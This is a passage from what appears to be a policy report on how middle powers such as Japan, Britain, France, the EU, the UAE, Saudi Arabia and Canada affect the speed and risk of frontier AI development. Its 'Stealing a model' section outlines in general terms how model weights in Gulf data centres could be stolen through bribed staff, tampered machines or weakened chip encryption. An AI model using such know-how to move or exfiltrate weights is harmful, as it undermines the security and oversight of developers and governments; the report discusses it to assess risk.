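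Japan's strongest contribution to frontier AI so far is private money. SoftBank Group, the parent of Noetra's core member SoftBank Corp., launched Stargate with OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX in January 2025. The partners planned to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years, with SoftBank Group in charge of the financing. By the end of 2025, the group had also invested more than $30 billion in OpenAI, for a stake of about 11%. That investment is about five times what the Japanese state will give Noetra over five years.

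SoftBank's investment probably helped OpenAI build faster, since a company with more cash can order chips and power earlier. But other investors were eager to buy OpenAI shares and might have supplied much of the money if SoftBank had not, so the size of the effect is unknown. The investment also has little to do with Japan's public programme, because SoftBank began investing in OpenAI before Noetra existed.

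As with the Korean programmes, there is no evidence that Noetra has affected American or Chinese developers. Noetra's cluster won't open for another year and a half. Chinese robot companies have more reason to watch it than OpenAI does, but there is no sign yet that any of them has changed its plans.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024, nine months before South Korea's. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, through which the state also bought its shares in Rapidus. The institute has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In December 2025 the government said it wanted to double the institute's staff soon and eventually reach about 200, roughly as many as the British institute has. No total is available for public spending on safety research in either Japan or South Korea, so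 the share of Japan's AI budget that goes to safety research is unknown.

### The two programmes side by side

| | South Korea's frontier programme | Japan's Noetra |
|---|---|---|
| State money | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) | about 1 trillion yen ($6.1 billion) over five years |
| Planned Nvidia chips | 10,000 | about 27,500 |
| H100-equivalents | about 88,000 | about 240,000 |
| Timing | programme starts March 2027 | cluster opens June 2028 |
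| Stated target | leading Chinese open models | a lead in physical AI |

South Korea is more likely than Japan to become an additional competitor in general-purpose AI, even though Japan plans to buy nearly three times as many chips. Korean companies already have models in the international rankings, and Korean ministers chose to compete with a rival that trains the same kind of model. A Korean lab that matched the best Chinese open models would first put pressure on Chinese developers. It could also spread dangerous capabilities if it published its models' weights.

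Japan's programme overlaps less with the work of the leading labs than South Korea's does, so it gives them less reason to hurry. Japan could also accept an international limit on frontier training more easily, because factory robots don't need a superintelligent model. South Korea would give up more under such a limit if its new programme went well.

Both governments want protection against a foreign cut-off, yet both plan to buy the same generation of chips from the same American company, so a single US government decision could stop both programmes from expanding. Their combined orders come to about 330,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the world's compute in July 2026, which is too small to slow the leaders by using up scarce chips.

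South Korea and Japan influence the speed of frontier AI most through companies that their governments only partly control. SK Hynix and Samsung supply memory to the leading AI companies, and SoftBank supplies capital. Either government could try to obtain something for safety in return, such as early access to new models for its AI safety institute. There is no evidence that either has attached such a condition to these sales or investments.

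## Case reports: the United Kingdom, France and the European Union

South Korea and Japan are paying for laboratories that they hope will catch up. Britain already had one of the best in the world, DeepMind, which Google bought. British governments have since relied on testing, selective investment and a close partnership with the United States. France has Mistral and plenty of nuclear electricity, while the European Union is planning large computing sites for companies and researchers across its member states.

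### The sale of DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for about £400 million. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, found no formal government statement on the sale and only one mention of DeepMind in Parliament that year, in a House of Lords debate on research funding months after the deal. No competition authority in Britain, the EU or the United States examined the purchase, according to *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Merger rules were based on revenue, and DeepMind had very little.

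In 2018 the investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the sale of DeepMind, or should now buy it back. Blocking the sale might not have kept a British laboratory at the frontier. DeepMind cited access to compute as one of its reasons for selling, and Britain had little to offer. By 2023 the country had 1.4% of the world's computing capacity and ranked tenth, down from third in 2005. Facebook had also reportedly been negotiating to buy DeepMind, so there was another potential American buyer.

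The sale's effect on the race is easier to see. Google gained the researchers who now lead its work on the Gemini models. Elon Musk has also said that he helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he worried about Google's control of DeepMind. Someone might have started a similar company anyway, but this is probably the clearest case of a middle power's laboratory speeding up frontier AI development. Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging mergers, but their model fixes the number of teams in advance, so it leaves out the possibility that a merger frightens someone else into joining the race.

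Since January 2022, the National Security and Investment Act has let ministers block takeovers of AI companies, so Britain could now stop a sale like DeepMind's to Google. DeepMind's headquarters are still in London, so Parliament can also make rules for many of the people who work on Google's frontier models. South Korea and Japan have nothing comparable. Google could respond to such rules, however, by moving the work to California.

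### Sovereign AI's bet on superintelligence

In January 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain was "in a race for the future" (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*). In April she launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million state fund for British AI companies. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, compares it to a venture capital firm. An investment committee picks the companies without ministers' involvement. Companies can also get free time on the state's supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day, and help with legal fees if they want to re-register in Britain (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*).

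The fund is small by the standards of the field. The science ministry, DSIT, says in *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* that a typical stake is £1 million to £10 million. The full £500 million is about 0.1% of what the five largest American cloud and internet companies expect to invest in 2026.

Its second investment was nonetheless in Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to go beyond the current frontier of AI. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), founded the company in 2025 to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human writing. The company says it wants "to make first contact with superintelligence" (Crowdfund Insider, *UK-based Ineffable Intelligence Receives $1.1 Billion Seed Round*, 2026). Its $1.1 billion seed round was the largest in European history.

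The state supplied very little of the money. The state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million, less than 2% of the total, and Sovereign AI added an undisclosed amount. The American venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia and Google also invested.

In its announcement, Sovereign AI (2026) praised companies "built and anchored in the UK" but didn't mention safety conditions or a right to block a sale. The government may have agreed terms in private, though a minor shareholder usually can't demand much. Japan kept a golden share in Rapidus, a chipmaker. A company trying to reach superintelligence by letting systems learn beyond human knowledge seems a better candidate for a golden share.

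Sovereign AI has also invested in Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI. This could well help British medicine, but Isomorphic belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so it's an odd investment for a fund meant to make the country less dependent.

### Computing sites without electricity

Britain's data centres face more obstacles than its start-ups. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that industrial electricity costs about three times as much as in the United States, and that some projects face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* (Coleman and Lawrence) cites an estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mostly because connecting to the grid takes ten months longer.

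The largest plans have had the worst setbacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* described a partnership with the British cloud company Nscale, which would start with up to 8,000 chips. OpenAI put the project on hold a week before Kendall launched Sovereign AI, and named regulation and energy costs as obstacles, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Nscale's flagship site is short of power, according to Cawley's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026), and may not be ready until the 2030s, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). Publicly backed projects are doing better, judging by EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026).

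| Project | Plan | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK (OpenAI and Nscale) | up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, perhaps 31,000 later | on hold since April 2026 |
| Nscale's flagship site | the country's largest AI supercomputer | may lack enough power until the 2030s |
| National supercomputer, Edinburgh | state-funded machine for science, such as weather and drug research | building frame complete in September 2026 |
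| Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone | a Scottish area for data centres and related firms | £300 million of new investment in August 2026 |

Even at full size, Stargate UK would have been modest. If its 31,000 chips were of the same generation as those in Colossus 2, they would have equalled about 78,000 H100s, a third of Japan's planned cluster. The pause probably didn't slow OpenAI much. If chip production limits how fast anyone can add compute in 2026, as CNAS says, OpenAI could install the same chips somewhere with cheaper electricity.

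UK ministers still want to build more computing capacity. In June the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a sovereign compute strategy and £1.1 billion for the chip industry (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). In November the growth minister called data centres "essential infrastructure" and said they would go ahead (Chen, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*, 2026). Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends the narrower aim of keeping enough computing power in the UK to run critical services, with any surplus going to start-ups, universities and projects with other middle powers. That would protect the country if foreign suppliers cut it off, without adding another frontier competitor.

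### From Kendall's plan to Burnham's taskforce

On 28 April, the day after the government announced its stake in Ineffable, Kendall set out a plan to work more closely with other middle powers (*Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, 2026). Britain would reduce its most dangerous dependencies rather than try to build everything itself. It would also try to become an "indispensable partner", investing jointly with allies in parts of the supply chain where they have an edge and cooperating with them on AI security. Reuters named France, Germany and Canada among the partners (*UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

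The plan had little funding. The only joint project Kendall gave a figure for was quantum research with Germany, at £6 million. She ruled out a pause in AI development, calling it a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, and promised that the new partnerships would not weaken ties with the United States.

The American partnership was already becoming less reliable. During President Trump's state visit in 2025, the two governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal, with promises of £150 billion of investment in Britain. By July 2026 the deal was reportedly on hold, according to Chatham House. In June, American export controls cut off British access to Anthropic's newest models for three weeks. Coleman and Lawrence note that even the AI Security Institute lost access, although its testing was supposed to earn Britain special treatment.

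*UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, had called for British AI that no foreign government could switch off. The same month, the government's science advisers asked for an AI sovereignty plan and warned that Britain could become merely a high-value customer (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

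By then Kendall's department was gone. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, broke it up, and four days later created an AI Taskforce modelled on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ollie Ilott, a founding director of the AI Security Institute, runs the taskforce. Burnham also moved the institute into the centre of government.

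Despite Ilott's background, the taskforce's remit is mainly growth and better public services. Coleman and Lawrence worry that it will do little more than get civil servants to use Claude. They want it to secure guaranteed access to advanced AI, partly through "compute for access" deals in which Britain would offer American developers sites and power in return for a promise not to cut off its access. Such deals would have mixed effects on catastrophic risk, because they would make Britain safer from American pressure but also help the leading developers expand.

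The taskforce does not appear to have published a plan or a target yet. Burnham has become more worried about safety. On 30 November he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. Two days earlier he had asked Hassabis, now DeepMind's chair, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, what they were seeing in their own research. Burnham might have had a right to this information from DeepMind if ministers had kept the company British.

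The government's latest Budget also added £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The combined £700 million is more than Sovereign AI has to invest. Without a breakdown, outsiders cannot tell how much of it goes to preventing a catastrophe and how much to ordinary computer security.

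### Mistral and its 3,000 chips

France has kept Mistral, Europe's best-known model builder, which three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, Europe's strongest chokepoint company in the chip supply chain, invested €1.3 billion of that and became Mistral's largest shareholder. But ASML does not make AI chips, so Mistral still has to buy them from Nvidia.

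Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. That many chips could perform 3 to 6 × 10^25 operations in a year at a third of their peak speed, which is below the frontier threshold. Mistral doesn't seem to lead even among the middle powers. In August, South Korea's science ministry ranked Motif 3 first outside the United States and China, implicitly placing every Mistral model lower.

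In June 2025 Mistral and Nvidia announced plans for a bigger cluster, a computing service with 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips in its first phase. These would equal about 45,000 H100s, roughly half of what South Korea's frontier programme intends to buy.

Mistral plans to sell much of this computing power to customers. According to Brookings, the company has expanded into running AI for regional customers and hosting other developers' models, while relying more on Microsoft for money and business. Brookings calls this France's most consequential contribution, but also a symptom of the pressure on a lone European champion. Mistral still trains its own models. Its hosting business gives European customers a supplier under European law, which helps with independence but puts little pressure on OpenAI to develop AI faster.

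A competitor's release can hurry a leading AI company. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". No American executive is known to have reacted this way to a Mistral model. DeepSeek had come close to OpenAI's best public model at what looked like a far lower cost, and Mistral has not done anything similar.

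### French pledges and French reactors

President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Most of the money was private and much of it was foreign, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a large data centre. It is unclear how much of the investment has produced working hardware. The best-known project is a data-centre campus near Paris with a capacity of up to 1.4 gigawatts, which the Emirati investor MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia planned to open in 2028.

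France's main advantage is electricity. Nuclear reactors generate about two-thirds of its supply, and in 2024 its net exports reached a record 89 terawatt-hours. That is an average of about 10 gigawatts, ten times the power of the first batch of chips in Colossus 2. Data centres couldn't use all of it, because exports fall on cold winter evenings and neighbouring countries rely on them. But a developer facing a long wait for a grid connection in Britain has good reason to consider building in France.

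Cheap nuclear power doesn't by itself make France more independent or the world safer. If France fills its sites with chips for Mistral, it strengthens a European developer that trails the leaders. If an American developer rents the sites, France helps a leader move faster and probably has little authority over it beyond the data centre itself. France could make access to its power conditional on safety measures, such as outside testing before a developer deploys a model trained there, but there's no indication that it has tried.

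France also places more weight on independence from the United States than Britain does. It initially opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, but the EU joined in June 2026. France has had a national AI safety evaluation institute since early 2025, which coordinates existing public bodies. Neither France nor the EU has published a total for safety spending that could be compared with these investments.

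### InvestAI and seven gigafactories

The EU was clearly aiming at the frontier when the European Commission announced InvestAI at the same Paris summit. The plan was to raise €200 billion, mostly from companies, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing sites that would each hold about 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the gigafactories to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together, and wanted companies and scientists to use them to develop very large models.

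The Commission took almost a year and a half to issue the tender. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion in public money, about half from the EU and the rest from national governments, and at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings observes that the public commitment had shrunk while American spending rose sharply.

South Korea has budgeted about $290,000 for each of its Rubin chips, presumably including servers and networking. As a rough estimate, the EU's full €30 billion would buy about 120,000 chips at that price, equal to just over 1 million H100s. This is three-quarters of the first batch in Colossus 2, or about 2.4% of the world's AI compute in July 2026. A lower price could double the number of chips, but the sites also need buildings and power.

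Dividing the money makes it much less useful for frontier training. Each of seven equal sites would get about 17,000 chips, fewer than Noetra plans to install and far fewer than the 100,000 in the original plan. A single site with the whole budget could attempt a large training run, but seven sites suit European politics better because governments compete over who will host the machines, whose company will lead and who will pay. The Commission's first call for expressions of interest, in 2025, drew 76 responses covering 60 sites in 16 countries.

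More money would be hard to find quickly. Brookings suggests a joint European bond for AI, but new common revenue requires every member state to agree, and repayment of the EU's pandemic borrowing begins in 2028. The gigafactories would also rely heavily on Nvidia chips, so the US government could delay them by refusing export licences. They should still make European companies and universities less dependent on American cloud services, which now seems a more realistic purpose than matching OpenAI.

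### Would a European frontier laboratory be careful?

Some European scientists and policy groups have long called for a "CERN for AI", a shared public laboratory that would hire its own researchers and train its own models, whereas a gigafactory rents out computing power. Brookings proposes an option between the two, with middle powers pooling large training runs, some basic model research and testing, and companies then building their own products on the results. Brookings doesn't expect this to match the United States.

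The objection to a true frontier laboratory is that it would add a competitor to the race, which in Gan's model makes a catastrophe more likely if the newcomer is as strong as the others. European governments that paid for a laboratory because they feared dependence would want it to catch up, and they would find it awkward to stop a model they had described as a matter of national survival. The officials in the FlowGPT exercise hesitated for much the same reason. Publishing the laboratory's model weights, as many European supporters of open AI development would like, would add the risk of misuse.

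Supporters can reply that a public laboratory, with no shareholders to satisfy, might care less than a company about getting ahead. It might publish its safety research, let outsiders inspect its work, and give European researchers a strong model to study when American companies or officials refuse them access. It could also provide a check on a dominant American or Chinese developer. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a cautious public entrant can make its rivals slow down if they believe it is cautious.

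The EU might be unusually good at making such a promise believable. If the laboratory's founding treaty barred it from training beyond a certain capability until independent testers approved, and only a unanimous vote could change that rule, rivals would have little reason to fear a sudden sprint. But the same unanimity requirement would make it hard to raise money, choose a site or respond to a technical surprise, so the laboratory might never get close enough to the frontier for its restraint to matter.

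Nobody has funded either version. A laboratory with a share of the gigafactory budget would be far behind the leaders, probably too far to affect them whether it was careful or reckless. The dispute would become urgent if Europe committed several hundred billion euros.

In that case, a laboratory that races seems more likely than a careful one. European politicians spend on AI because they fear losing access to foreign models, and a laboratory that promised to stay behind whenever safety required it would do little to calm that fear. Supporters of a careful laboratory would need to get its limits into law before the first big training run, while there was still no European model to defend. A laboratory that did only safety research would be cheaper and wouldn't face this problem. It would need access to strong models, but if Washington cut off the American ones again, it could use Chinese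 open-weight models for much of its work.

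## Case reports: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Canada and India

European governments are struggling to find electricity and money for large AI sites. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plenty of both and are using them to host American developers. Canada has outstanding AI researchers but little compute, while India has a huge market and only modest models of its own.

### Abu Dhabi's deal with Washington

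When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus there, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and American companies would help run it. The deal reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The UAE promised to prevent the technology from being diverted, and both governments agreed to tighten checks on customers.

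The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

G42 had started to turn away from China before the deal. It had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, which worried American officials. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The company then sold its Chinese investments, and in 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*).

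The break did not extend to Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen model family. Naver Cloud lost its place in South Korea's contest over its use of Qwen.

K2 Think is one of several Emirati models. The most ambitious was Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute published with open weights in 2023. It has 180 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text). That takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the frontier threshold. The Falcon models of the next two years were much smaller. G42's current ambitions are more commercial. In October 2026 Xiao presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

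### From licences to a list of approved companies

In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which supports the exports, asks the department to publish the requirements so that companies know what to build. Publishing them would also let outsiders judge whether they are strict enough.

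The institute calls the sale modest because a gigawatt of compute needs about 500,000 chips. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would use about a third of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi.

In July 2026 the United States largely dropped the need for case-by-case licences for AI chip exports to the UAE. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI could receive the chips there without a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* cautions that the controls remain in place. The rule widens the exceptions, and Washington must approve each recipient by name.

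The UAE's export-control upgrade had as much to do with war as with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's status as a defence partner and its support in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. According to Freifeld, the UAE is now the only country in its export-control group that belongs to none of the international export-control regimes. Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade.

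### What stands in the desert in late 2026

The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a cluster for OpenAI. On 18 November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no capacity in operation, but projected that the first two buildings would start operating in December with 200 megawatts of power and computing capacity equivalent to about 253,000 H100s. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that the buildings were complete by 8 December.

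| Project | Power | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First two buildings of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | complete |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 megawatts | Epoch AI expects it around January 2028 |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4,000 megawatts | plan under revision |
| Humain's October expansion with Nvidia | 84 megawatts | announced |
| Humain's long-term plans | more than 6,000 megawatts | Humain is seeking money and customers |

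Once the first two buildings are full of working chips, they could perform 10^26 operations in one to two weeks at a third of their peak speed. The UAE would then have enough compute on its soil for a frontier training run, though OpenAI would be using it. This would happen about a year and a half before Japan's Noetra cluster opens. The full gigawatt would power about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the first batch in Colossus 2. If world compute keeps doubling every nine months, that will be about 1% of the total in January 2028.

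The war has changed the plans for the rest of the campus. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, Emirati officials will probably spread the later data centres across the country and are considering air defences and underground halls. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

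### Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and xAI among its partners. Humain also offers its own computers, a chatbot and an Arabic model called Allam. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said he wants Saudi Arabia to become the third-largest AI provider after the United States and China. That goal is to sell computing power, and Humain could reach it without training a frontier model.

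Humain's plans are far ahead of its construction. الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that the company wants more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. In November it signed loans of up to $667 million with a state infrastructure fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), $293 million of this pays for chips that need about 25 megawatts, and the other $373 million pays for power connections that could serve up to 1 gigawatt.

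Humain may also have trouble finding customers (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). An unnamed American company has signed up for 50 of the 84 megawatts that Humain added in October, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

### How a host speeds up a developer

Hosting data centers can help an American developer grow faster even if the host country never trains a frontier model. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips in Stargate UAE and OpenAI uses them. It estimates the cost at $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt. If G42 pays, OpenAI can rent the chips and spend its own capital on something else.

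OpenAI may also get the buildings sooner. Workers began clearing the land in June 2025, so the first two took about eighteen months. Emirati residents also lack the means Americans have to block a data centre. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that the town of Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres and that residents oppose a Stargate site in Michigan.

The Abu Dhabi campus can help OpenAI train models even if no training happens there. The two governments presented it as a place to serve customers within 3,200 kilometres, an area with nearly half the world's population. Serving those customers from Abu Dhabi frees chips elsewhere that OpenAI can use for training.

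How much hosting adds to total computing power depends on what is scarce. While chips are the main limit, a chip installed in Abu Dhabi is unavailable to a data center in Texas, so hosting mainly changes where the computing happens. Hosting adds more once developers can get more chips than they can power or pay for.

The United States already has several times as much compute as China, though the Middle East Institute argues that the country needs Gulf capacity to stay ahead. Given that lead, and because OpenAI's closest rival is Anthropic, extra compute for OpenAI affects its contest with Anthropic at least as much as the contest with China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, helping a runner-up close the gap makes a disaster more likely.

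Gulf investment has probably mattered more so far than Gulf data centers, which had supplied OpenAI with no compute by mid-November. The Emirati investment company MGX helped launch Stargate and has invested in OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, but told staff in a July 2025 message, which Wired published, that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without the region's capital. MGX later invested in Anthropic too.

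This is the most direct evidence in the country cases that a middle power can affect how fast a leading developer moves. But it is only the judgement of one executive, Amodei, in a message defending a decision he expected to be unpopular. Other investors might have supplied the money, though perhaps on worse terms.

### Stealing a model

A developer that serves a model from a data center in Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy of the weights there, even if it trained the model in Texas. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. In 2024 researchers at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and tampering with the machines. Encryption on the chips makes theft harder, but researchers have found ways around such protections.

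Someone could steal weights from an American site too, but in the Gulf the host government has a capable intelligence service and authority over the guards, the technicians and the building. In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence operatives had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and foreign officials. The UAE would risk its chip supply, and perhaps American military protection, if Washington caught it stealing a model, but that risk would not deter a Chinese or Russian spy in the same building.

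There is no known theft of model weights from a Gulf data centre, but this is weak reassurance because the main site has barely opened. The new plan to spread the campus over many sites would protect it against missiles, but it could also make theft easier because G42 would have more places to guard against spies.

### Chinese customers and smuggled chips

Chinese developers could gain access to chips in the Gulf by smuggling them out or by renting them over the internet. The newest systems are harder to smuggle because Nvidia sells them as liquid-cooled racks that weigh more than a tonne and that an inspector can count. Renting is easier because no hardware has to move, and a Chinese company could train a model on the chips through a subsidiary or a middleman.

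The United States tightened its rules on such rentals in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to overseas data centres that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, none of them in the Gulf: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

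Enforcing a law on remote access depends on information about who the customers are. G42 is likely to know much more about its customers than an official in Washington does, and it has a commercial interest in keeping them. The July change also removed a regular occasion for officials to ask questions. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the change would end debate within the administration over licences for companies like G42, some of which had been contentious because the companies might serve Chinese customers.

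### A sheikh with several roles

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed controls G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser, the chairman of its AI council and a brother of its president. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called him "a true believer in AGI, and a dear personal friend", according to The National (2025). One member of a ruling family therefore has influence over the host company, the security services and some of the money behind the leading developers.

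The worst possibility for catastrophic risk is that such a government uses powerful AI to make its rule permanent or to dominate its neighbours. A good American model might be enough for surveillance and cyberattacks, so the government may not need its own. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. The developers can refuse particular uses, but that may be harder when the government is also their landlord and investor.

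American supervision may also be biased. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who opposes the July rule, says the sheikh secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Under the rule, American officials are to "favorably review" MGX's own chip applications. This does not prove that anyone traded chips for money, but it would give an official who found a security problem at G42 reason to hesitate before reporting it.

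### Washington's hold, and the Chinese alternative

Supporters of the Gulf deals reply that the host country depends on the United States. G42 needs American chips to expand and replace its machines, American software to run them and American customers to pay for them. Washington can take a company off the approved list. The UAE also relies on American forces against Iran, which gives Washington more leverage than the export rules do.

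This leverage is greatest before the chips are delivered. If the UAE broke the agreement in 2028, the United States could stop new shipments, but the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents already there would keep working for years. OpenAI would depend on the site by then, so the UAE could also make threats.

Supporters also warn that the Gulf would otherwise buy from China. Huawei could probably sell the Gulf some chips, and G42 has used Huawei equipment before. But Huawei makes few AI chips compared with Nvidia, and Chinese developers want the ones it makes. If Washington had refused to sell, the Gulf would more likely have had a much smaller data-centre industry, at least for the next few years. Competition from China is a better argument for selling the Gulf ordinary AI services than for placing a gigawatt of frontier compute there.

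Hosting in the Gulf seems more likely to raise catastrophic risk than to lower it. It gives the leaders more capacity and adds another place from which their models could be stolen, and neither government is known to have asked for any safety measure beyond protecting the technology. No figure for public spending on AI safety is known for either country, although G42 has published a safety framework. A stricter deal could change this judgement, for instance if it kept the most capable models out of the region until independent inspectors had tested the sites.

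### Canada's researchers and Cohere

Canada's largest contribution to frontier AI was its researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built a neural network in 2012 that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom. Google bought their start-up the next year. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. As with DeepMind, American companies employed researchers whom a middle power had helped train.

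Aidan Gomez, another Toronto researcher, helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2019 he co-founded Cohere, which sells models to companies and governments that want to keep their data on their own machines. Its Command A model, from 2025, needs only two chips to run, which suits a bank or a ministry. The model puts no obvious competitive pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic.

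The Canadian government treats Cohere as a way to become less dependent, but the company still relies on American suppliers. In 2024 the government promised Cohere up to C$240 million for compute in a new Canadian data centre, which the American company CoreWeave would run with Nvidia chips. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, puts Canada's whole compute strategy at £1.1 billion. At the price South Korea expects to pay, that would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi should hold more than five times as much compute.

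Canada spends a noticeable share of its AI money on safety. Its AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024, has a budget of C$50 million over five years, about a fortieth of the compute strategy's budget. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the country's best-known AI researchers, founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. If LawZero succeeds, developers everywhere could use its AI to check their own agents.

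Canada's partnership with Britain is the more concrete of its two main AI partnerships. Canada's safety institute supports the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on keeping AI systems under control that began in 2025 with £15 million. RUSI's commentary proposes adding joint testing, shared purchasing standards and staff exchanges. It argues that Britain and Canada can't win a race to build ever larger models and should compete on putting AI to use instead. This would keep both countries out of the frontier race, but the plan also includes a joint programme to get AI into their armed forces faster, which has its own dangers.

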